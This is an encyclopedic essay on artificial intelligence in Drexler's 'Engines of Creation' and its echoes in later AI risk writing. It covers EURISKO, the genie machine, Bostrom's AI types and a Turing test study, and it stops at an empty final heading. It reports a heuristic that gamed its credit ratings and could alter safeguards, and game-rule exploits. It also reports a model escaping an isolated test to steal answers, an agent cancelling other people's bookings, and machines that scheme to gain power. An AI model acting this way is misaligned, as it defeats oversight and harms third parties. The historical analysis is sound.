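# Artificial intelligence in Drexler's "Engines of Creation" (1986) and its later echoes in AI risk arguments

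## The book, its author and the ideas it starts from

*Engines of Creation* (1986) is a book for general readers by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Its main subject is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects by precisely placing atoms and molecules, and its second is artificial intelligence. Drexler expected machines to take over engineering design, to think far faster than people and perhaps to displace them. He treated the two technologies together because he thought each would speed up the other. Anchor Books published the first edition in New York, and Oxford University Press published another in 1990. Translations into Japanese, Spanish, Russian, Italian, French and Chinese came out between 1992 and 2005.

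### Drexler and the 1981 paper

Drexler, born in 1955, came to the subject from space engineering. He was working at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he published *Molecular engineering* (1981), a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The argument starts from proteins, the chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes and do most of the mechanical and chemical work in a living cell. Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold, and this looked like a barrier to designing new ones. Drexler answered that a designer need not understand every natural chain, only find some chains, among the immense number possible, that fold predictably. Designed proteins could then serve as machines that hold reactive molecules in position, and these could build better machines out of tougher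 materials. In a short 1988 postscript, Drexler noted that protein design had progressed substantially compared with the prediction of natural structures.

The book expanded this paper and added a discussion of the social consequences. Drexler later earned a doctorate at MIT and turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical treatment of the same machinery. According to the EA Forum's biographical entry *Eric Drexler*, his more recent research has focused on AI risk, where he developed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services. His *About the Author* page lists advisory roles at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Drexler is therefore both a possible source for the later arguments and one of the people making them.

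### The plan of the book

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote the foreword, which Drexler kept in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). Minsky compares long-range forecasting to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", and credits Drexler with giving each important argument several supports. He also suggests that trillions of tiny processors working in parallel might make up an intelligent machine. Minsky calls the thinking "technically sound", but chemistry was not his field, so his judgment deserves more weight on computers than on chemistry.

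The book has fifteen chapters in three parts. The first part, "The Foundations of Foresight", covers molecular machinery, evolution and the method of forecasting. The second, "Profiles of the Possible", describes what the technology might bring: abundant goods, thinking machines, spaceflight, medicine and long life. The third, "Dangers and Hopes", covers weapons, accidents, strategy and the institutions that might help people judge technical facts. AI is the subject of chapter 5 ("Thinking Machines") and appears again in chapter 11 ("Engines of Destruction") as a source of danger and of power for states. In chapter 12 ("Strategies and Survival"), Drexler asks how anyone could trust such systems and use them for defence.

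### Assemblers, replicators, nanocomputers and design-ahead

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that bonds atoms or molecules into place under programmed instructions. The nearest natural example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Ribosomes can make only proteins, but Drexler's assembler would work with a much wider range of chemical building blocks. In chapter 1 he concludes that assemblers will let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". In chapter 4 he illustrates this with a rocket engine that assemblers grow in a vat of fluid, following plans stored in a central "seed".

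A replicator is a system that can build copies of itself. In the book it usually means a machine based on assemblers. Drexler's glossary uses a rabbit to distinguish replicators that pass on changes from those that don't. A rabbit's genes are copied along with any changes in them, so they can evolve. The rabbit also reproduces, but its young don't inherit a notch in its ear. Engineers might therefore build a machine that copies itself but doesn't evolve. This distinction is relevant to the fear of gray goo, the book's name for uncontrolled replicators that consume or crowd out living things.

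A nanocomputer is a computer with parts on the scale of molecules. Drexler's example in chapter 1 is a mechanical computer whose rods slide and block one another, much like the brass calculating engines of the nineteenth century. He estimates that, with parts a few atoms wide and a billion bytes of storage, it would fit in a box a micron across, about the size of a bacterium. Mechanical signals travel some 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth of the distance to cover, so even this machine would be faster than the electronics of 1986. Drexler chose a mechanical design because it was easy to analyse, and he expected molecular electronics to perform better.

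Design-ahead means designing devices before the tools to build them exist, so that people can make them as soon as the tools arrive. An engineer can design the rods and bearings of a nanocomputer today and test them in simulation, although no workshop can produce one. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is a book-length example. A new tool ordinarily leads to years of trial and error, but designs prepared in advance would remove much of that delay. The assembler breakthrough, the moment when the first working assemblers exist and can begin to build others, could then bring many inventions at once.

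### Variation and selection

In chapter 2, Drexler develops the premise underlying the book, that genes, ideas, machines and minds all improve by variation and selection. His first example is an experiment in which biochemists put RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced variants, and those that copied fastest took over, though nobody had designed them. Drexler extends the pattern to ideas by drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had coined the word "meme" for an idea, tune or habit that spreads from mind to mind. Engineers follow the same pattern when they sketch alternatives, test them and keep what works. People also follow it when they think, trying out notions and dropping most of them.

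Drexler grants that engineers, unlike mutations, look ahead, but he holds that foresight only moves trial and error into the head or onto paper, where failures do less harm. This is enough for his argument about AI. If design consists of generating candidates and testing them, then a program that does both can design, and he thought EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, was an early example. The argument is weaker on testing. A computer can check a circuit layout in moments, but a new drug or alloy has to go through a laboratory, and variation is of little use if nobody can quickly tell good variants from bad ones.

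The premise also has a darker implication, on which the later chapters depend. Selection favours whatever gets copied, whether or not it benefits anyone. A chain letter, for example, spreads because it includes an instruction to send it on. Drexler applies the same reasoning to competing companies and states. Those that decline a powerful technology may fall behind those that adopt it, even if everyone would prefer that no one built it.

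### Projecting without predicting

Chapter 3 opens with three questions about the future: "What is possible, what is achievable, and what is desirable?" To answer the first, Drexler separates projecting from predicting. Predicting means saying what will happen, and perhaps when. He considers this difficult for the details of technology and impossible for the content of new science, since anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it. Projecting means asking what known physical law would allow someone to build, without saying who will build it or when. By the 1920s, for example, rocket pioneers could calculate that a large enough multistage rocket would reach the Moon, though none of them could have predicted that the Apollo programme would do it in 1969.

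Drexler thinks assemblers can be firmly projected. Cells already contain molecular machines that follow instructions, and chemists know a great deal about how atoms bond, so he sees the remaining work as engineering. He places programmed general AI, meaning software that can think across the whole range of human subjects, "beyond firm projection". Human brains prove that a physical object can think, but programmers do not yet know what to write, and finding out would take new discoveries.

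Drexler had little existing AI to draw on in 1986. The field's commercial successes were expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In *The State of the Art* (1984), the journalist George Johnson described software for building such systems and listed financial planning, medical diagnosis, geological exploration and circuit design among their uses. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s, advised on blood infections using several hundred rules. Under one of these, roughly, a bacterium that is rod-shaped, stains in a certain way and grows without oxygen probably belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI International, did similar work for geologists and helped to locate a molybdenum deposit in Washington State. These programs could match specialists on a narrow problem but could not handle anything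 outside it. Governments in Japan and the United States were paying for more ambitious work. Only a minority of researchers were yet working on neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's systems.

Twenty years later, Drexler reported that "revolutionary advances in machine intelligence continued to await new ideas". Machine intelligence has since advanced enormously, and nobody has built an assembler. This does not refute chapter 3, because a projection does not include a date, but it does mean that a firmer projection does not reliably indicate which of two technologies will come first. The order matters because several of the book's arguments about AI assume that assemblers will be available to supply the hardware.

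### Reception and the dispute over assemblers

The book found readers among AI researchers and computer hobbyists early on. Hans Moravec (1986), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who would soon publish his own forecast of machines that surpass people, reviewed it for *Technology Review* that October. A writer in the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! (1987) told readers that Drexler was not a mystic and cited Minsky's support as evidence. The reviewer in Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986* praised the book's attempt to work out how to regulate a technology well before it existed.

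Chemists and physicists were harder to persuade. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He objected that any "fingers" able to handle single atoms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied in their published exchange of 2003 that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without such fingers, and that assemblers would not need them either. In his 2006 account, Drexler maintains that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. By then Drexler had also changed his own design, proposing desktop factories in place of tiny self-replicating machines, which he now thought needlessly complex and inefficient.

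Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council to review the federal nanotechnology programme, and in 2006 the council's committee examined the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Drexler quotes its conclusion that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies of such machinery "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". He welcomed this as the first informed judgement on the subject. The committee did treat his work as serious science, but its assessment was less confident than "firm projection" suggests.

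The physicist Richard Jones reached a similar position in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no broken physical laws. But many vital components were still "black boxes", and he thought Drexler's supporters seriously underestimated the strong surface forces and constant jostling of Brownian motion at the molecular scale. He also saw no clear route from soft, protein-like machines to the hard, diamond-like ones Drexler wanted.

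The dispute today is mostly about practicality. In a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that molecular technology has kept improving but has stayed "wet, stochastic and dirty", closer to chemistry than to Drexler's rigid machines. He still values the book as serious speculation. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that people in the field were still building tools to build other tools.

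### Borrowing and parallel

A reader of Jones's blog, Soft Machines, appeared to credit *Engines of Creation* with inspiring Smalley's work on fullerenes. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, replied in the comments that Smalley and his colleagues announced the discovery in 1985 and that Smalley first read the book in 1991. The book therefore could not have inspired the discovery, but Smalley did say that it had helped to draw him into nanotechnology.

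Claims about the book's influence on AI risk arguments need the same check. An idea in a later text is a documented borrowing if the text cites the book for it or the text's author says it came from there. A parallel is a later argument that resembles the book's, with no evidence that it came from there. Resemblance proves little because Drexler had predecessors. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in ability that results when AI systems build better AI systems, and a later writer could have taken the idea from him or arrived at it independently. Knowing Drexler personally is not enough to show borrowing either. The author of a parallel may still have read the book, since people forget where they first met an idea and seldom cite a popular paperback for it.

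## Two kinds of artificial intelligence, technical and social

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divides AI into technical and social. Technical AI is "adapted to deal with the physical world", and work on it leads toward automated science and automated engineering, meaning software that generates and tests designs itself. Social AI is "adapted to deal with human minds", and work on it leads toward machines that converse like people. A program that designs bridges must account for steel and wind, but it doesn't need to model how people think. In an endnote, Drexler concedes that the boundary can blur. For example, an engineering program that takes orders in plain English has to work out what the customer wants.

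Drexler measured success in social AI by the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Drexler thought passing required more than thinking, because the machine would also have to "mimic human knowledge and human intelligence", which he called "a special, more difficult challenge". A program that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine, so it would have to hide this skill, a requirement that would not apply to a program for designing engines.

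He concluded that an advanced automated engineering system might be easier to build than a machine that could pass the test. He also thought it would matter more, because it could speed up the development of other technologies, including assemblers. He expected that some writers and politicians would deny that machines were intelligent until one could talk, while engineers would recognise intelligence in other forms.

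### Programming a mind or copying a brain

Drexler gives two routes to general AI. In the first, programmers work out how to write it. In the second, engineers copy the brain's neural structure without understanding how it produces thought. They find out how each type of nerve cell responds to incoming signals, trace the connections between cells, and build devices that respond and connect in the same way. If the copy is close enough, it should think. A copy made of faster materials could also think much faster than the original.

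Drexler could not firmly predict that programmers would create general AI. The second route is to copy a human brain, which nobody has yet done. This requires no theory of thought, only very good instruments and a great deal of work, so a reader who doubts the programmers still has a reason to expect thinking machines. The argument assumes that cells and their connections hold everything that matters, and that someone could record them in enough detail.

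The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the first route. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people understand situations against a background of bodily experience and common sense that nobody can write down as rules. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) summarises his point as being that static rules cannot capture the constantly shifting context of human thought. For example, a rule about when to speak loudly needs further rules for libraries and fire alarms, and each of those needs its own exceptions.

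Drexler replies in an endnote. He considers Dreyfus's reasoning loose, but his main point is that the book's conclusions would hold even if Dreyfus were right. Automated engineering does not require what Dreyfus regarded as genuine intelligence, and copying the brain avoids the objection because it involves working with nerve cells rather than writing rules about meaning. The two men's views were closer than they appear in the endnote. If Dreyfus was right about rules, programmers would succeed at narrow technical work long before they produced a convincing conversation partner, which is roughly the order Drexler expected.

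Neither route produced today's language models, whose developers didn't write the rules of conversation or trace anyone's neurons. They build a large network of simple numerical units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, and train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the network after its errors. The second route was still the better guess in one respect, because developers do get a working system without understanding how it works, although they start from human writing instead of the brain.

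Dreyfus's practical predictions have done badly. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) notes that he doubted computers would beat chess champions or handle ambiguity. They now do both. The same essay tries to extend his philosophical case to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer represents words as lists of numbers. It scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results, a calculation called a dot product. The essay argues that this replaces the endless regress of rules but still reduces relevance to arithmetic, in a system that doesn't care about anything. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect a worse engine design, so Drexler's first reply applies here too.

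### Language models take the Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, ran the Turing test in close to its original form. Their study first circulated in 2025, and the final version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). An interrogator chats by text with two "witnesses" on a split screen, one human and one machine, and after five minutes says which is the human. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

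The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each played with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The "persona" set also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The comparison systems were OpenAI's older GPT-4o, with the basic instructions, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

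| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators in both groups judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than they did the actual humans, by a margin too large to be chance. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not simply guessing. Because five minutes is short, the researchers repeated the test at fifteen minutes, with 205 new online participants and 396 games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, which scored 59%. Llama scored 56% and ELIZA 17%. The interrogators were ordinary members of the public, and Jones and Bergen leave open whether experts, or people rewarded for being right,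 would do better.

The results support part of what Drexler wrote about mimicry. With the basic instructions, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it knew far more. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Verdicts that a witness was human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass. Bergen suggests, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires.

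### The order in which the abilities arrived

Whether technical AI came before social AI, as Drexler expected, depends on what counts as social AI. If fluent conversation is enough, he was wrong. By the end of 2022 language models could chat about almost any subject while making elementary mistakes in arithmetic, and general models took on serious technical work only afterwards. If social AI means passing Turing's test, the answer is less clear. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time. By the time GPT-4.5 passed, models were already writing a good deal of working software, though this fell well short of the automated engineering Drexler had in mind. Narrow expert systems such as MYCIN had come decades earlier.

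Drexler's reason for the ordering has held up less well than the ordering itself. He saw imitating people as an extra task beyond being intelligent, which makes sense if programmers have to supply each ability separately. But a language model learns from human writing, so it picks up people's opinions, complaints and turns of phrase before it can reliably check a proof. In the Turing test study, asking witnesses about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that the training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which may make such answers easy to imitate. Technical skill improved later, partly because developers trained models on problems whose answers a computer could check.

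The distinction is mostly no longer useful for classifying systems, since the same model can console a user and correct a program, but it is still useful for classifying abilities. ELIZA has no technical knowledge, yet it passed for human about as often as GPT-4o did when given basic instructions. A system can therefore have social ability without technical ability, even though developers now usually build the two together.

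A drawback of training a general model on human writing is that it learns about people whether or not its task requires it. On Drexler's scheme, someone could build an engineering system that knew nothing about people, and it would presumably be bad at manipulating them.

Drexler's claim that technical AI matters more is harder to settle. Jones and Bergen warn that machines able to pass for people could take over work that consists of short exchanges and could give their controllers influence over opinion. These effects would be large, but Drexler judged importance by whether a technology speeds up other inventions, and these effects would not. Near the end of chapter 5, he also calls social AI a potentially grave threat and asks readers to consider the damage done by "the merely human intelligence of terrorists and demagogues".

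### A machine that could plot and scheme

Drexler makes this threat more specific in an endnote to chapter 5. He says that a machine that could pass the Turing test would be able to "plot and scheme", and that it could persuade people to give it more ability. The first claim follows almost directly from the test. People flatter, bargain and lie in conversation, so a machine that can imitate them in any conversation has to be able to do the same. The second claim explains how a machine without hands or weapons could still gain power, by persuading someone to help it. Later writers on confining AI also worry that a system might talk its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

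The endnote is about ability, not motive, and so is the evidence from the Turing test experiments. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, and GPT-4.5 lied well enough to beat real people. But the researchers had told it to lie, and interrogators lost nothing by believing it. The study did not test whether a model could get someone to hand over a password or a larger computer, which is a different task.

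An AI system may be able to escape isolation without persuading anyone. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes a hacking test that OpenAI gave an unreleased model in an isolated environment. The model got onto the open internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. Technical skill was enough for this escape, although Drexler associated scheming with social AI.

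### The genie machine and Bostrom's four types

Drexler's most powerful machine combines both kinds of AI with assemblers. Social AI understands a request, technical AI designs something to meet it, and the assemblers build it. He calls this a "genie machine" and writes, "What you ask for, it will produce." He then cites "Arabian legend and universal common sense" as reasons to take the danger very seriously. The legends suggest at least two dangers: the person making the wish may want something terrible, or the genie may grant a harmless wish literally, in a way nobody wanted.

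Later work on AI alignment has turned the second danger into a set of technical problems. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference page on AI systems that carry out limited tasks, includes the problem of specifying exactly what such a system should and should not do. One proposal is to show the system examples of burritos and have it learn the narrowest simple concept that covers them, so that the next thing it makes is a burrito. Another is "mild optimization", under which a system told to paint one car pink would do so and stop, instead of covering the universe with pink cars. Existing agents have the problem on a small scale. Schneier on Security mentions one that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

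The word "genie" reappears in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the name of one of four types of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes all four. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool, unlike the other three, is not directed at goals.

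Bostrom's four types differ mainly in how much a system decides for itself, while Drexler's two kinds differ in what it understands, so a technical AI could belong to any of the four. If it returns a blueprint on request, it is an oracle or a tool. With assemblers and permission to carry out orders, it becomes a genie in both men's sense. Bostrom considers this the more dangerous arrangement, and suggests that if a genie would need strong physical containment, it may be better to ask an oracle for blueprints. He doesn't think the labels offer much protection, though, because genies and sovereigns differ only slightly and each type could more or less do what the others do.

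Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, challenges even the blueprint-only arrangement. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, he argues that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and search a vast number of possible answers for a good one. If he is right, producing only drawings does not by itself make a design program safe. The argument is stronger against a system that plans its own research than against one that answers from what it has already learned.

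Bostrom knew Drexler's work years before 2014. In a 2009 paper on the future of humanity, he cited Drexler on the possibility of nanotechnological weapons far more destructive than nuclear or biological ones. In the next sentence, he cited Yudkowsky on superintelligent machines. Drexler later joined Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report that treats advanced AI as a collection of services.

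Bostrom's genie resembles Drexler's, but this evidence doesn't show that it came from *Engines of Creation*. *Superintelligence 15* doesn't mention Drexler, although a summary could easily leave out a citation. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had also compared learning machines to the djinni of the *Arabian Nights* in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), so the image was available elsewhere. Some later writers have credited Bostrom with coining the term, but in 1986 Drexler was already using "genie" for an AI that grants requests.

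## Automated engineering and the EURISKO program

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler forecasts that programs will gradually take over more of the designer's work, starting with software that engineers were already using in 1986. Computer-aided design began as an electronic drawing board that stored and redrew the parts an engineer drew on the screen. Later programs could also calculate how a part would behave, such as how far it would bend under a load. With a silicon compiler, an engineer specified what a chip should do, and the program worked out a layout of transistors and wires that would do it. But silicon compilers applied fixed rules, so they produced competent chips of a familiar kind. Drexler's next step was software that generates unfamiliar designs, tests them in simulation and improves the best ones.

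Drexler expected people and programs to share engineering work at first. An engineer would type in goals and sketch ideas, and the system would return refined versions with graphs and explanations. The goals would become more general over the years, until software could create "bold new designs without human help".

Drexler writes that automated engineering will "not only speed the assembler breakthrough, it will increase the leap that follows". It would speed the breakthrough because assemblers have to be designed, and software could invent and simulate molecular machines faster than chemists could by hand. It would increase the leap because the same software could design products for assemblers to make before any assembler existed, which Drexler calls design-ahead.

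These two effects partly conflict. An earlier breakthrough leaves less time to accumulate designs, so the stock grows only if the design rate rises by a larger factor than the wait shrinks. For example, if software works ten times as fast and halves the wait, five times as many designs will be ready when the breakthrough comes. The designs also have to work, and since nobody will have been able to build one, that depends on how good the simulator is, as it did for EURISKO, the chapter's main example.

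### How EURISKO worked

Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 as the successor to AM, the Automated Mathematician, his program for exploring elementary mathematics. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look for examples of a new concept". It started from set theory and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but then began to produce nonsense, including numbers that were both odd and even. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit arithmetic, and he built EURISKO to develop new heuristics as it ran.

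*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stores each concept as a record with labelled slots, one of which, called Worth, holds a rating from 0 to 1,000. The program picks a topic, takes the most promising task from that topic's list and applies whichever heuristics seem relevant. It then reviews the results, adjusts its ratings and may add new tasks to the list. In a war game, for example, the energy gun's Worth fell from an initial 500 to 100 after simulated ships that relied on it kept losing to ships with enough armour to resist it.

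Heuristics are records of the same kind, so one heuristic can modify another. In one run, a rule that recommended generalising any successful operation selected a heuristic called H12. H12 required several conditions to hold together, and EURISKO made a variant that required only one of them. The variant came up for consideration much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. The program gave each new rule only a limited chance of being followed, tracked the results and kept the and/or rule permanently.

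Lenat's Stanford colleague Russell Greiner described the aim similarly in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981). EURISKO was meant to cover everything from chip design to mathematics, so he considered it essential that the program adapt itself to each field as automatically as possible.

### The fleet tournaments of 1981 and 1982

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules run to more than a hundred pages. Players choose about 50 features for each ship, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every combination. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game. EURISKO designed fleets, ran simulated battles between them, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson,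 some 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked.

Most of the human entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that such fleets were best, and Lenat had given EURISKO a similar starting fleet. The program ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent sank about 15 of these in the first exchange of fire and lost about five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

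The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. The design came about by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a beaten fleet in a simulation and the winners could not destroy it. Under the rules, a losing side could leave such a ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repair and, in effect, start the battle again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the 1981 final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

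The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs. Many of EURISKO's designs became illegal or useless, but some of its general heuristics still applied, such as one that favoured nearly extreme solutions over fully extreme ones. A new fleet, mostly of fast ships with no armour, won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

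Drexler uses the tournaments to illustrate the power of people and AI working together, and he repeats Lenat's estimate that about 60 percent of the credit belonged to Lenat and 40 percent to the program. Lenat writes that neither could have won alone. He credits EURISKO with all the innovative designs and with recognising the importance of most of them, and himself with recognising the rest and catching errors that would have wasted a great deal of computing time. Lenat doesn't explain how he arrived at the percentages, so they are best read as an impression. They support Drexler's forecast of a partnership between engineer and machine much better than his forecast of design without human help.

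Drexler doesn't mention how the fleets won. Lenat says that EURISKO found loopholes in the rules and little that would apply to real naval design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Exploiting the rules works in a game, but a real aircraft could crash if its design exploited an error in the simulator. Drexler moves directly from evolving fleets to evolving passenger jets, and the comparison holds only as far as the jet simulator is accurate.

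EURISKO's work on electronics was closer to real engineering. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that three experiments on three-dimensional chips produced some novel designs and design rules. One device computed two logical functions at once from seven small regions of material. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and James Gibbons, the project's electronics expert, took on the problem of making them. Johnson notes that one compact memory cell would have worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip. Drexler could fairly write that EURISKO had invented electronic devices, but the inventions were designs, and a person had to judge whether they could be manufactured.

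### The heuristic that took credit for everything

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not at first see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded heuristics that contributed to valuable discoveries, so H59 earned its high Worth without discovering anything.

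Drexler calls such heuristics parasites. He says Lenat improved the program's "mental immune system" by giving it heuristics for shedding them. Lenat describes a different remedy in his account of H59. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard he added, so he eventually set aside a small amount of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He may have tried both, but adding heuristics does not fix the original weakness, because a parasite could rewrite them too.

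Researchers would now call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is calculated, without doing what the score was meant to measure. H59 was much simpler than a modern language model. It arose from trial changes to code and survived because it received high ratings, and nothing in EURISKO represented the difference between earned and unearned credit. A language model that games a test, by contrast, may be able to describe both the intended task and the flaw in the scoring.

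H59 also tampered with the records on which the ratings depended. The crewing trick was a milder form of gaming, since it exploited a gap in the rules without changing them. Lenat guarded against the tampering but used the crewing trick in a tournament, because he wanted a high score there. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, includes both H59 and the winning fleets in her public list of AI systems that satisfied the letter of an objective but missed its purpose.

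### Why the program stalled

EURISKO did much worse in mathematics than in the game. After about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, it had evaluated about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. But Lenat reports, "sadly", that it produced no powerful new heuristics specific to either field. He suggests that mathematicians had already found what was easy to find, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

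Lenat also came to think that AM's early success had been partly luck. AM stored mathematical concepts as short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, so a small random edit often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics did not match Lisp in this way. Many were more than a page long, and random edits usually made them useless. Lenat divided the heuristics among many more slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and the edits began to work again. But he had to add about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concede that getting a program to learn new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had first thought.

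Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, investigated the problem by rebuilding the program. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) introduces his version, Cyrano, and argues that each round of discovery must produce concepts that the next round can use. AM's most important step did not meet this requirement. One of its heuristics replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, which made lists of equal length identical and gave AM something equivalent to counting. But the heuristic could handle only simple changes to lists and could not work with the numbers it had helped to define. In a later paper, also called *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) points out that AM used the heuristic only once, and that Lenat, not AM, recognised the result and named it "Numbers".

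Haase still thought that a discovery program would eventually have to revise its own methods. His criticism therefore shows that being able to rewrite heuristics isn't enough to keep the process going, not that self-modifying design software is impossible.

Lenat's list of suitable subjects is also relevant to Drexler's forecast. The field should be little explored, with more possibilities than a person could search by hand, and the program must be able to run or simulate experiments. A program that learns from a simulator can't go beyond the knowledge built into it, so a simulation of Newtonian physics might lead it to Newton's laws but never to Einstein's. This is a serious limitation for automated science, but it matters less for assemblers, which Drexler thought engineers could design from known physical law.

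### Doubts about Lenat's account and the recovered code

Lenat's programs were controversial from early on. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM had behaved in novel ways but called it a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. Haase, by contrast, thought Lenat had done an unusual amount to explain what went wrong, in a field where researchers tended to drop projects after a few good examples.

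The more damaging complaint was that Lenat never released EURISKO's code, so outsiders could not inspect it. One commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely difficult to believe" that the program had worked as advertised, given how Lenat responded to requests for it. The commenter was astonished that researchers and journalists had taken Lenat's word.

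Lenat's fleets beat their opponents in public, and a magazine for Traveller players published the tournament results in 1981, with a complete listing of the winning design. How the designs came about is less certain, since Lenat is almost the only source for that.

Some of the evidence has since turned up. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis in November 2023, shortly after Lenat's death. The search led to an archive of Stanford's old AI computers, which had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. The files included AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. Another enthusiast later ran EURISKO "with almost no changes" on a revived version of its original programming system.

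The rerun rules out the suspicion that there was no working program, but it doesn't reproduce the tournament result. *Eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, reports that the people restoring the program had promised to release the Traveller material but had not yet done so. Lenat also did the fleet runs on Xerox machines, and the version he used there may be lost. If someone ran the recovered program without the morning edits and got a similar fleet, the 40 percent figure would look low.

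### How the story reached Yudkowsky and Bostrom

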